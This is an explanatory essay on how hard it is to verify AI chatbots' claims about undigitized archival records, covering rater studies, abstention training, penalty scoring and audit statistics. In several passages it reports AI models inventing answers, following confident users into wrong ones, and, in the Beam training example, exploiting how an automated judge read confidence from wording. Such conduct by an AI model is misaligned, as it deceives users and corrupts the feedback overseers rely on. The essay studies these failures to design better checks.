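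SciArena found a similar pattern among researchers who compared answers. In the humanities and social sciences, a second expert chose the same answer as the first 78% of the time, the lowest figure of the four fields. When researchers judged the same pair of answers again at least two weeks later, they repeated their own choice 96% of the time, but this consistency doesn't show that their choices were correct.

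Raters also work much faster than anyone could search an archive. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 people judged feedback on fiction. In *LMR-BENCH* (2025), specialists, most of them experienced researchers, evaluated code that AI agents had written to reproduce published research. The table compares their speed with that of raters in the other studies.

| Study | What the rater judged | Time per item |
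|---|---|---|
| *Help Me Write a Story* | Feedback on a story | 82 seconds (median) |
| Jain and colleagues, first round | One sentence, with web search | 2.4 minutes |
| Hosking and colleagues | Two texts, for several kinds of error | Under 3 minutes |
| Wen and colleagues, stories | One answer and its argument | 3 minutes (limit) |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | One program | About 9 minutes |
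| *LMR-BENCH* | One piece of code | About 10 minutes |

The time for Hosking and colleagues is an estimate based on the raters' pay, which was 60p per pair of texts and a median of more than £13 an hour. The time for Jain and colleagues comes from the number of ratings per hour. All of these times are shorter than 15 minutes, the smallest unit of searching that The National Archives sells.

Two studies found little sign that slower raters are more accurate. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports a correlation of only 0.099 between time and accuracy. Among people who saw just an AI's explanation, the correlation was −0.539, meaning that those who took longer tended to do worse. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes a study of 1,364 people whose accuracy mostly stayed between 60% and 75%, however long they took. Seeing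 a language model's answer made them considerably more confident.

People spend longer on questions they find hard, so neither result shows that extra time is useless. The correct answers in the story task came from readers with no time limit, which suggests that raters made some of their mistakes because they rushed, and that extra time helps when there is more to read.

### When the document is out of reach

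The main difference between these experiments and archival claims is that raters in the experiments could usually have learned more with another hour, by finishing the story, running more tests or opening another web page. A rater judging a quotation from the 1931 memo could spend all day at a desk without learning any more about what the memo says.

This difference probably makes raters worse at telling invented claims from genuine ones than the experiments suggest, though no study here tested this. Even after training, raters in the story task rejected 30–35% of the wrong answers, and presumably they caught some of those by finding the relevant passage. Without the story, they would have had to judge by whether the argument sounded right. More time, better pay and practice would probably also help less, because they work partly by getting people to look things up.

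It is less certain that raters would accept more invented claims. A rater who knows that a quotation can't be checked may reject it out of suspicion, but would then reject genuine quotations too. The experiments give little idea of how often this would happen, because they pushed raters towards a verdict. Jain and colleagues let raters answer that they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, but asked them to avoid that answer and counted it as wrong, although it would often be the right answer for an archival claim.

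Historians would still catch some inventions that other raters miss. They might notice that a ministry didn't exist in 1931, or that a clerk couldn't have held the rank the memo gives him, much as Evans could doubt the Dresden death toll given the city's population. But they would miss the more plausible inventions, and training would make those more common, as in the earlier example with five kinds of invention.

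## Does training on checkable claims teach honesty about the rest?

Raters can't check a quotation from an undigitized memo, but they can check many other claims, and a developer could train a model on those alone. The hope is that rewarding the model for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance when it would otherwise be wrong, will teach it to answer only when it knows, whatever the subject. Asked about Setsuko's diary, it would then say that it knew of no public record of the text, as DeepSeek did in Sand's test, even if its training had included no questions about diaries.

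Training on checkable claims could reward a narrower habit as much as honesty. A model might become careful about dates and prizes, which graders look up, but keep inventing archive box numbers, which they don't. Its answers in training would be the same as an honest model's, so more feedback of the same kind would reward both equally. A model could also learn that specific answers are usually rewarded, because they are often right on questions with an answer key.

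The experiments that bear on this used mathematics, trivia and logic puzzles. None of them tested archival claims.

### Which claims can a grader check?

A grader at a screen can check only what is online and searchable. Historians have measured how much this limit affects their own work. In *Illusionary Order*, Milligan (2013) counted newspaper names in 1,025 dissertations on Canadian history from 1997 to 2010. Searchable databases of the Toronto Star and the Globe and Mail appeared in 2002, while the Montreal Gazette and the Toronto Telegram had nothing comparable.

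| Newspaper | Searchable database | Mentions in 1998 (67 dissertations) | Mentions in 2010 (69 dissertations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto Star | Yes | 74 | 753 |
| Globe and Mail | Yes | 58 | 708 |
| Montreal Gazette | No | 136 | 162 |
| Toronto Telegram | No | 31 | 19 |

The two searchable papers' share of these mentions rose from 44% to 89%. A single dissertation can distort a year's count, and in 2008 one supplied more than half the mentions of the Globe and Mail. But the rise also appears in yearly averages that leave out the extremes. Milligan adds that historians rarely, if ever, acknowledged the change.

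Searching does turn up things that historians would otherwise have missed. *The Transnational and the Text-Searchable* (Putnam 2016) describes how Putnam found a mention of "Benbow's Follies" in a Costa Rican newspaper she had read on microfilm. In three minutes on Google Books, she learned that William Benbow was an African American showman. She then found decades of Caribbean tours in digitized newspapers that none of the histories of American music had mentioned. But Benbow was easy to find because he advertised. Putnam warns that newspapers make up much of the searchable record and that English-language material from the 19th and early 20th centuries dominates it. People who were rural or illiterate, or who never moved away, hardly appear in it.

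She expected the language gap to shrink, and a project on China's Qing dynasty had already digitized more than 1.5 million documents. She was less hopeful about basic facts about ordinary people, such as how many lived in a place and what work they did, because the handwritten records containing them vary so much in form.

Developers select test and training questions in much the same way, because each question needs a known answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes training a language model on factual questions with search-verified answers. Such a set couldn't include a question about the clerk in the 1931 memo. It also couldn't include a question whose correct answer is that no such memo exists, unless somebody had already gone through the files.

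A test built from online sources can greatly overstate a model's accuracy. Suppose a model's specific answers are right 80% of the time when the evidence is online and 10% of the time when it exists only on paper. The model would score 80% on the test, but a user who asked equal numbers of both kinds of question would get correct answers only 45% of the time. Such a gap is plausible because models learn mainly from digital text, so the claims that graders can check are often the ones a model is most likely to know.

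Training can still teach a model to abstain, because a search engine can find many facts that the model doesn't remember. On questions about those facts, the grader can reward the model for admitting ignorance and penalize it for guessing. The model has no memory of an undigitized memo's contents either, so the habit might well extend to questions about the memo. This is probably the best reason to hope that training on checkable claims teaches honesty about the rest.

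### Why do models guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace invented answers to two stages of a model's development. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous number of documents. It can learn spelling from patterns in that text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can learn it only if the text includes it.

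The main theorem in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" relates a pretrained model's errors to how well it can classify statements as valid or invalid. If the model's probabilities match real text reasonably well and there are many more wrong answers than right ones, its error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements. When no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, the model classifies them badly, so it must also produce errors about them.

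A model's error rate on facts such as birthdays can be estimated from the facts that appear only once in its training text. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. By a method Alan Turing devised, the chance that the next such statement would be about someone new is about 200/1,000, or 20%. A model that produces birthday statements in the same proportions as real text will therefore have to guess about a fifth of the time, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right on each guess.

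Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). According to *Innovation* (2026), one form of that result is not useful for very large collections of text without a further assumption.

The argument fits archives well in one respect. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the 2025 paper, gives town meeting notes as an example of a source whose facts may appear only once in the training text, and an undigitized memo doesn't appear there at all. But the theorem describes pretrained models producing text like their training text, so we can't use it to predict how often a finished chatbot will invent a memo's contents. The theorem also doesn't make invention inevitable, because a program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise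 replied "I don't know" would never invent anything.

After pretraining, developers refine the model and choose between versions partly by their scores on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, any guess that might be right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. A guess with a 5% chance of being right averages 0.05, while an admission scores 0. Web search doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still scores higher when the search finds nothing, as it usually would for an undigitized record.

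The 2026 version also measures how many correct answers a model loses by being cautious. Four leading models of late 2025 answered each of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA twice. If a model judged its two answers inconsistent, it withheld them. For OpenAI's GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to about 14%, but correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A ranking by accuracy alone would therefore favor GPT-5 without the consistency check, even though it gave about three times as many wrong answers.

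### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues recommend a remedy that some school examinations already use, which is to take points away for wrong answers. Their addition is to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

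*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version prints 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. With a 70% chance, it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain.

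Several recent training methods apply the same idea on different scales. *TruthRL* (2025) deducts a point for a wrong answer, and Beam's training gives half a point for abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) lets the threshold vary and gives 0.85 as an example.

| Scoring method | Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
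| *TruthRL* | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Beam | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Kalai and colleagues, *t* = 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, threshold 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.85 | 85% |

A 50% threshold seems too low for archival quotations. Few historians would print a quotation if they thought there was a 45% chance it was invented.

The rule works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the incentive doesn't guarantee that it can. In the SimpleQA experiment, models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero when they answered each question only once, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

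The skewed sample makes this harder. Suppose the model that is right 80% of the time about online evidence and 10% of the time about undigitized records learns in training to treat all its specific answers as 80% likely to be right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, it will answer every question and average 0.2 points per question in training. On undigitized records it would average 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points, but nobody would calculate that score without an answer key.

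The penalty also applies only when graders know an answer is wrong. If they catch a share *c* of invented answers and give the rest full credit, an invented answer earns (1 − *c*) − 3*c*, or 1 − 4*c*, points on average. It scores higher than an admission of ignorance unless graders catch at least a quarter of invented answers. If they catch 5%, an invented answer averages 0.8 points.

Training can go wrong even when the grader has the correct answer. The Beam developers first tried a reward with five levels. A confident correct answer earned the most, followed by a hedged correct answer, an abstention, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer. The automated judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this. This is a small example of the worry that a model will adapt to how its judge works. The developers then switched to the three outcomes in the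 table. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model then learned to abstain selectively without refusing everywhere.

### Does the habit carry over?

Early studies tested whether ability carries over from easy questions to hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) used four sets of questions, ranging from third-grade science to college level. Models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found less encouraging results for models that write out solutions to mathematical problems. Their performance fell when they were trained on easy problems and tested on hard ones, and also when they were trained on hard problems and tested on easy ones.

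These results are old by the field's standards, and they measure correctness, not honesty. Hard exam questions also differ from questions about an unread memo, which a model can't answer however skilled it is.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a more relevant experiment. The researchers used only mathematics to train a small model to give well-calibrated confidence estimates, such that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. They then tested it on SimpleQA without further training. It got very few answers right, but its calibration was significantly better than the original model's and rivaled that of much stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also scored well on how reliably its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so it wasn't just reporting low confidence everywhere. A second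 way of estimating confidence transferred less well.

This is the best evidence that training on checkable claims could teach honesty about the rest, and other work suggests how that could happen. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model Qwen 80B abstained according to its own confidence, even without being told what threshold to use. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 67.5%. If its confidence about an undigitized memo were low, it would tend to abstain. But SimpleQA can't show whether the model's confidence about such a memo would be low, because every SimpleQA question has a known answer.

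Other studies found that models can improve only on the questions that received feedback. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) trained models that interpret images, using feedback from another model. On a mathematics test, one model gained 9.6 percentage points on the training questions and 8.0 on questions held back. On MMMU, a test covering many subjects, six combinations of models gained an average of 3.52 points on the training questions and lost 1.42 on the others. A developer who measured only the training questions would have seen an improvement on both tests.

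*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training with an automatic verifier and training with a reward model. Training on ordinary chat with a reward model improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. With a verifier, open-ended answers stopped improving at a lower level than with a reward model, whatever questions the researchers used. The study measured the quality of answers, not their honesty, but it is a reason to doubt that training only on what a program can verify is enough to improve everything else.

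Examples that teach a model to abstain may also need to be matched to that model, since a question that one model can't answer may be easy for another. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trained a model on examples generated by a different family of models, and the trained model kept answering when it should have abstained. This is transfer between models, not between kinds of claim, but it makes a general stock of "I don't know" examples look less useful.

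Training data for abstention also tends to come from subjects where the right response is easy to establish. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to decline an unanswerable question and then explain what is wrong or missing. Its training questions are mostly mathematical, because an existing collection pairs answerable problems with unanswerable ones and explains why each of the latter can't be answered. An archival version might pair a question about a real letter with one about a nonexistent letter, but somebody would have to search all 40 boxes to confirm that the second letter doesn't exist.

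### What happens when nobody can look it up?

In an informal test in May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. In November 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different wrong expansion. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate how models can answer obscure questions wrongly, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

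Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) offer more systematic evidence in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*. They asked eight models 200 questions and then had a scripted user push a particular answer for three turns. Where the question had a correct answer, the user pushed a wrong one. The researchers excluded conversations in which the model endorsed the pushed answer before any pressure, and recorded how often models endorsed it at the end of the remaining ones. For logic puzzles, they measured how much work it took to check the user's answer by the smallest number of clues needed to refute it.

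| What the user pushed | Conversations in which the model adopted it |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer about an established fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that takes 12 or 16 clues to refute | 48.0% |
| An exact value for an unknowable quantity | 8.0% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

These models accepted the user's claim far more often when it was hard to check. Checking in this experiment, though, meant the model reasoning through a puzzle, not a rater visiting an archive. On the difficult puzzles, models accepted the user's claim in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of those about puzzles they couldn't. Yang and colleagues conclude that models mostly follow a confident user when they have no verified answer of their own, and seldom abandon an answer they have verified.

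When two models were rerun with maximum reasoning, they never adopted the wrong answer in 1,196 conversations about reasoning problems. Extra reasoning wouldn't help with a question about an undigitized memo, because the question, unlike a puzzle, doesn't contain all the information needed to answer it.

The questions about unknowable quantities come closest to this situation. They asked for exact values of things that nobody has measured or that don't exist. Models gave in to the user much less often on these questions than on the hardest puzzles, and Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to training in truthfulness. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B never adopted the user's figure, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 35.6% of conversations. The first two results are encouraging, since a model evidently can hold back when no answer is available.

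But the test used only 25 such questions, and their wording may have given away that they had no answer. A question about what a clerk wrote in a 1931 memo gives no such clue about whether the memo is online, in a box at Kew or nonexistent. The test also measured whether models went along with a user's figure, not how often they invented one unprompted.

In all of these transfer studies, researchers could score the new questions because they already had the answers or knew that none existed. To find out whether caution learned on SimpleQA extends to archival claims, such as one about a letter in box 12, someone would have to open the boxes and check a sample of those claims.

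## How should a small number of archival checks be spent?

Suppose a developer has 10,000 archival claims from a chatbot and can pay for 100 audits, meaning full checks against the original records. Which claims to audit depends on the purpose. Audits meant to deter invention have to be frequent and hard to predict, and cover every kind of claim the model might invent. To measure how many claims are wrong, the developer needs a random sample, which can be fairly small. But a random sample is a poor way to correct the most harmful errors, because most of the audits would go to claims that are right or don't matter much.

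A sample that suits one purpose can mislead when used for another. Wiki Education's review of flagged articles was a sensible way to find bad ones, but it couldn't measure the overall failure rate.

The methods below come from economics, statistics and computer science. Nobody has tested them on archival claims, so the archival figures are calculations from stated assumptions.

### How many audits would deter invention?

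Suppose a model gains a reward of *g* when it invents a claim and nobody notices, loses *L* when an audit exposes the invention, and gets 0 for admitting that it doesn't know. Auditors check a share *p* of claims, and each audit of an invention exposes it with probability *d*. The average reward for inventing is then

(1 − *pd*) × *g* − *pd* × *L* = *g* − *pd* × (*g* + *L*)

Admitting ignorance pays better only if this is below zero, which requires

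*pd* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

With *g* = 1 and *L* = 9, the right-hand side is 0.1. If auditors catch half of the inventions they examine (*d* = 0.5), they must check more than 20% of claims. An auditor can miss an invention by giving up before the last box, or by finding a real file at the reference and overlooking that the quotation isn't in it.

Auditing 20% of 10,000 claims means 2,000 audits. If each takes four hours, the total cost is £352,000 at the South West Heritage Trust's rate of £44 an hour, or about £1.25 million at The National Archives' rate of £155.80. The four hours are an assumption. Staff might find a file with an exact reference in 15 minutes, while searching 40 uncatalogued boxes takes 20 hours.

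Quicker audits can take less time in total, even if they miss more. A one-hour check that exposes only 20% of inventions would have to cover half of the claims, but would take 5,000 hours instead of 8,000. This works only if the quick check has some chance of exposing each kind of invention. A check that stops after confirming that the file exists will never expose a false quotation from a real file, so no number of such checks would deter that kind of invention.

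A larger penalty appears to save even more money. With *L* = 99, the required audit rate falls to 2%, and 200 audits would cost £35,200.

Economists have studied this trade-off for decades as costly state verification. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analyzed agreements in which one side, such as a firm, knows its own profits and the other, such as an investor, can learn them only through an expensive audit. If the two sides decide in advance exactly which reports lead to an audit, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays a fixed sum and is audited only when it says it can't pay. Applied to a chatbot, this would mean auditing its specific claims and mostly not its admissions of ignorance, since an admission earns nothing when an undetected invention would earn *g*.

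Townsend also showed that random audits can be better than guaranteed ones. In his example, a firm that lies about a good year keeps nothing if an audit exposes the lie. A guaranteed audit is more than enough to deter lying, so the two sides can agree on a slightly lower chance of an audit and the firm will still tell the truth. If keeping nothing is bad enough for the firm, the chance can be close to zero.

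### Why is a model in training different?

The firm in this theory knows the odds of an audit and works out whether lying is worthwhile, so the possibility of an audit can keep it honest even if the audit never happens. But training changes a model through the rewards it receives, so an audit that nobody carries out has no effect on it. The SimpleQA results showed that stating the penalty in the question helps only partly.

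A calculating firm could read the penalty in its contract, but a model has to learn it from the audits, and this removes most of the saving from a larger penalty. At the 20% audit rate, the model loses 9 points on one invention in ten and gains 1 point on each of the others. At the 2% rate with *L* = 99, it loses 99 points on one in a hundred and gains 1 point on each of the others. The average is zero in both cases, but rewards vary much more in the second, so estimating the average equally well takes 11 times as many examples. Auditors check a tenth as large a share of those examples, so they do about 10% more audits in total.

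The firm also knows when it is lying, whereas a model may be unable to tell whether a quotation came from a source or from guesswork. Suppose half of its specific claims are genuine, it can't tell which, and genuine claims earn 1 point even when audited. At a 20% audit rate, specific claims would still earn about 0.5 points on average, so the model would keep making them. Only an audit rate above 40% would discourage the inventions, and it would discourage the genuine claims too.

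An average audit rate can also hide large gaps. If auditors check 40% of claims about wills, which are easy to look up, and none of an equal number about ministry memos, the overall rate is 20%, but the model always gains by inventing a memo. Each kind of claim the model can distinguish needs an audit rate above the threshold, including those that are expensive to check.

### Does it help to pay raters for agreeing?

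Raters also need an incentive to check, since accepting a plausible answer is easier. Peer prediction schemes pay raters according to how their reports compare with those of other raters. These schemes seem to reduce the need for audits, because the developer can pay raters for agreeing without knowing the right answer.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows how rewarding raters for agreement can fail. In its model, raters can work to learn something about an item's quality, or they can use a signal that takes no effort to observe and is the same for everyone. The main example is students grading each other's essays, where that signal might be length or formatting. If all the students grade by formatting, they agree and collect the reward. The scheme relies only on their reports, so it can't be used to distinguish this from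 honest agreement.

Gao and colleagues then added occasional spot checks by a trusted grader and compared paying raters for agreement on the unchecked work with paying everyone the same amount for it. They proved that the agreement scheme needs at least as many spot checks as the fixed payment if it meets one condition. The condition is that raters would do better by all being lazy if effort were free and nobody checked. Under fairly natural conditions, the result applied to every general-purpose agreement scheme they knew of.

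A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose careful work costs a rater 1 point of effort. In a spot check, a careful rater earns 8 points on average and a lazy one earns 3. With a fixed payment for unchecked work, effort pays if *p* × (8 − 3) > 1, so checking just over 20% of the work is enough. Now suppose unchecked work instead earns 2 points for agreeing with another rater. Lazy raters always agree and earn 2, while careful raters agree 80% of the time and earn 1.6. For everyone to be better off working carefully than being lazy together, *p* has to satisfy

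8*p* + 1.6(1 − *p*) − 1 > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which means checking about 26% of the work. The reward for agreement has made laziness more attractive, and the extra spot checks have to make up for it.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, object that this result depends on restrictive assumptions. Gao and colleagues fixed the size of the payments, although larger rewards for passing a spot check would reduce the number of checks needed. They also paid for each task separately, although a tournament that pays raters by rank can motivate them more cheaply. And they assumed that lazy raters all see the same signal. In simulations with 50 workers and 500 tasks, Xu and colleagues found that two simple agreement schemes could motivate fairly high effort better than spot-checking 60% of the tasks.

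The objection is good for some kinds of work but weaker for archival claims. In those simulations, workers who made no effort answered at random, so they rarely agreed by accident. Raters who haven't seen a memo may well agree on a wrong verdict, just as transcribers can share a misreading, but here the scheme would reward them for agreeing. Xu and colleagues themselves warn that it is much easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true, and that rewarding judgments of the first kind may encourage invented answers.

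Neither scheme is likely to send raters to an archive. Seeing one easily found file at The National Archives costs £64.07, so with a 20% chance of a spot check, a careful rater would have to earn at least £320 more than a careless one whenever a check took place. A more realistic use of the spot checks would be to reward raters for reporting that they couldn't confirm a claim.

### How well can 100 audits measure the error rate?

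Measurement is much cheaper than deterrence. If 30% of the claims are wrong and auditors check 100 at random, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 39%. The precision depends almost entirely on the number of audits, so 100 audits would work about as well for a million claims as for 10,000. Deterrence at a 20% audit rate would require 200,000 audits for a million claims.

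Machine verdicts can make the estimate more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that combines many machine predictions with a small number of reliable measurements. For an error rate, it works as follows:

1. A machine judges all 10,000 claims, and the developer calculates the share it marks as wrong.
2. Auditors check a separate random sample of 100 claims, which the machine also judges.
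3. The developer calculates how far the machine's error rate in the sample differs from the auditors' and corrects the first figure by that amount.

Suppose the machine marks 25% of the 10,000 claims as wrong. In the sample, it misses seven errors that the auditors found and wrongly condemns two good claims, so its count is five points too low. The corrected estimate is 30%. The standard error is

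√(variance of the discrepancy / audits + variance of the verdicts / machine-judged claims)

The discrepancy is the machine's verdict minus the auditor's, where a verdict is 1 if the claim is judged wrong and 0 if it is judged right. Its variance here is about 0.09, which gives a standard error of √(0.09/100 + 0.19/10,000) = 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points. Auditors working alone would need about 229 audits to reach the same standard error.

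The method can also make the estimate less precise. If the machine marked 30% of claims as wrong at random, the variance of the discrepancy would be 0.42 and the standard error would rise to 6.5 points, worse than using the audits alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the machine's verdicts a weight. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the audits. The best weight can be estimated from the data, and the result is then essentially never worse than either of these. In the first example, the best weight is about 0.8, which lowers the standard error only slightly, to 2.9 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same weighted formula to evaluate AI output and notes that, for any fixed weight, the estimate stays correct on average even if the machine is biased.

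For undigitized records, it may often be best to give a checker's verdicts a weight near zero. Suppose a checker finds 4% of the genuine records online and can't assess the other claims. If 30% of the claims are wrong, 100 audits combined with the best weighting of its verdicts would be about as informative as 101 audits without the checker.

Better statistics can't fully make up for a weak judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a machine judge no more accurate than the model it is judging can at best halve the number of true labels needed. They found even smaller savings in practice. The example with 229 audits saves more than half because its checker is right about 91% of the time and the model only 70%. A checker that can't open the records is unlikely to be that much more accurate than the model.

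Comparing two chatbots is harder still. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction for a judge's errors on one model may not hold for another. Suppose two chatbots each invent 30% of their claims, but a machine judge catches 80% of the first one's invented claims and only half of the second one's, which are more plausible. The judge would report rates of 24% and 15%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the second chatbot invents less. Checking a random sample of each chatbot's claims against the archives would reveal the mistake.

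Rare errors also need more audits. If 1% of claims are invented, 100 random audits have a 37% chance of missing them all. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), corrected machine verdicts have the greatest advantage over human checks alone when about half of the answers are right.

All of these estimates require a random sample. Auditors will be tempted to replace a claim about a closed file with one that is easier to check, but claims about closed files may be wrong more often. It is better to keep these claims in the sample and report them as unchecked. If auditors complete 90 of 100 audits and find 27 errors, the error rate in the sample is between 27% and 37%, depending on how many of the ten unchecked claims are wrong.

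### Which errors should auditors correct first?

When the aim is to prevent harm, the most suspicious claim isn't always the best one to audit. The table gives three hypothetical claims, on the assumption that an audit always settles the question.

| Claim | Chance that it is wrong | Harm if it is wrong | Cost of the audit | Expected harm prevented per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contents of a will in an inheritance dispute | 10% | £20,000 | £64 | £31 |
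| A letter somewhere in 40 uncatalogued boxes, cited in a land claim | 60% | £5,000 | £880 | £3.41 |
| A clerk's words, quoted in a magazine article | 50% | £200 | £64 | £1.56 |

The claim about the will is the least likely to be wrong but the most worth checking. In practice, the harm from an error is hard to estimate, and a chatbot's developer often won't know how a user intends to use an answer.

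A machine can help decide which claims to audit by estimating the chance that each is wrong. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a system with an unreliable check that takes little effort and a reliable one that takes much more. The unreliable check gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. If the scores are calibrated, the best policy has two thresholds. The system accepts answers above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest for the reliable check.

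Suppose an audit costs £64, accepting a wrong claim does £500 of harm, and rejecting a right one does £200. For a claim with score *w*, accepting costs 500 × (1 − *w*) on average and rejecting costs 200 × *w*. Accepting is cheaper than an audit when *w* is above 0.87, and rejecting is cheaper when it is below 0.32, so the system should audit only the claims in between. An audit that requires an £880 search is never worth the money at these levels of harm, so the system has to accept or reject each claim on its score alone.

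Calibration alone doesn't make the scores useful. Kiyani and colleagues point out that a perfectly calibrated checker can give every answer the same score. A machine that can't see the memos might correctly estimate that 70% of the claims are right and score each one 0.7. At £64 per audit, the rule would then send all 10,000 claims to the archive. The scores save audits only if many of them are close to 0 or 1, a property Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

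### Choosing between cheap and expensive verifiers

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, October 2026) extends this method to a choice between several cheap verifiers. Its algorithm, OMVV, picks one verifier for each answer and combines the verifier's score with the share of the model's other answers to the same question that agree with it. It then accepts the answer, rejects it or sends it to an "oracle", a source that supplies the correct verdict. It also sends the oracle a small random sample of the answers it would otherwise have accepted or rejected. Without these checks, a verifier that confidently accepts wrong answers might go undetected. The algorithm uses the oracle's verdicts to adjust its thresholds and help choose the next verifier.

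The experiments used two small Qwen models as verifiers, at 10% and 20% of the oracle's cost. GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each of 1,600 questions in mathematics, logic, trivia and algebra. On all four tasks, OMVV solved more problems at a lower cost than either verifier did with the earlier method. It solved 85.5% of the logic puzzles, compared with 75.0% and 72.5%. It consulted the oracle for about 15% to 25% of answers and accepted between 14% and 20% of the wrong ones, while the single verifiers accepted between 26% and 84%. The gains came from several changes at once, so they don't show how much the choice of verifier contributed.

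The results depend on easy access to the truth. The algorithm can query the oracle at any time, and each query costs only five to ten times as much as a cheap verifier. The oracle was a program with the correct answers for the logic puzzles and algebra, but it was GPT-4o for the other two tasks, so its mistakes there counted as the truth. An archive may take a month to reply and may be unable to settle the question. Its £64 charge is several hundred times the 18 cents it cost to check a news article online with an AI agent.

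At that price, checking 15% to 25% of 10,000 claims in an archive would cost roughly £95,000 to £158,000. If 3,000 of the claims were wrong and the system accepted a fifth of those, which is the limit Hajihashemi and Shen set in their experiments, it would still accept 600 wrong claims.

One part of the method, comparing several answers to the same question, could be done without consulting the record, much like the consistency check on SimpleQA. Asking a chatbot for the same quotation five times takes little effort, and conflicting versions would be a good reason to audit or reject the claim. Five identical versions would be weak evidence that the quotation is genuine, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

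The random checks matter as well. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a system that passes a question from a small model to a large one and then, if the answer is still too uncertain, to a human expert. The paper assumes that each referral to the expert reveals the true answer, and the system adjusts its thresholds using only those cases. Without random checks, such a system could miss the most convincing invented archival claims, because it never refers the answers it is confident about.

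### Can one sample serve two purposes?

A developer can audit suspicious claims at a higher rate and still estimate the overall error rate, as long as auditors choose claims at random within each group and the developer knows each group's probability of selection. Suppose a machine marks 1,000 of the 10,000 claims as suspicious. Of these, 60% are wrong, compared with about 27% of the other 9,000, so the overall error rate is 30%. The table compares three ways to allocate 100 audits.

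| Suspicious claims audited | Other claims audited | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 (a simple random sample) | About 90 | 30 | 4.6 points |
| 50 | 50 | 43 | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 0 | 60 | No estimate possible |

With 50 audits in each group, each audited claim represents 20 claims in the suspicious group and 180 in the other. Weighting the errors accordingly gives the correct overall error rate on average. The auditors find 13 more errors than they would with a simple random sample, but the estimate of the overall rate is somewhat less precise.

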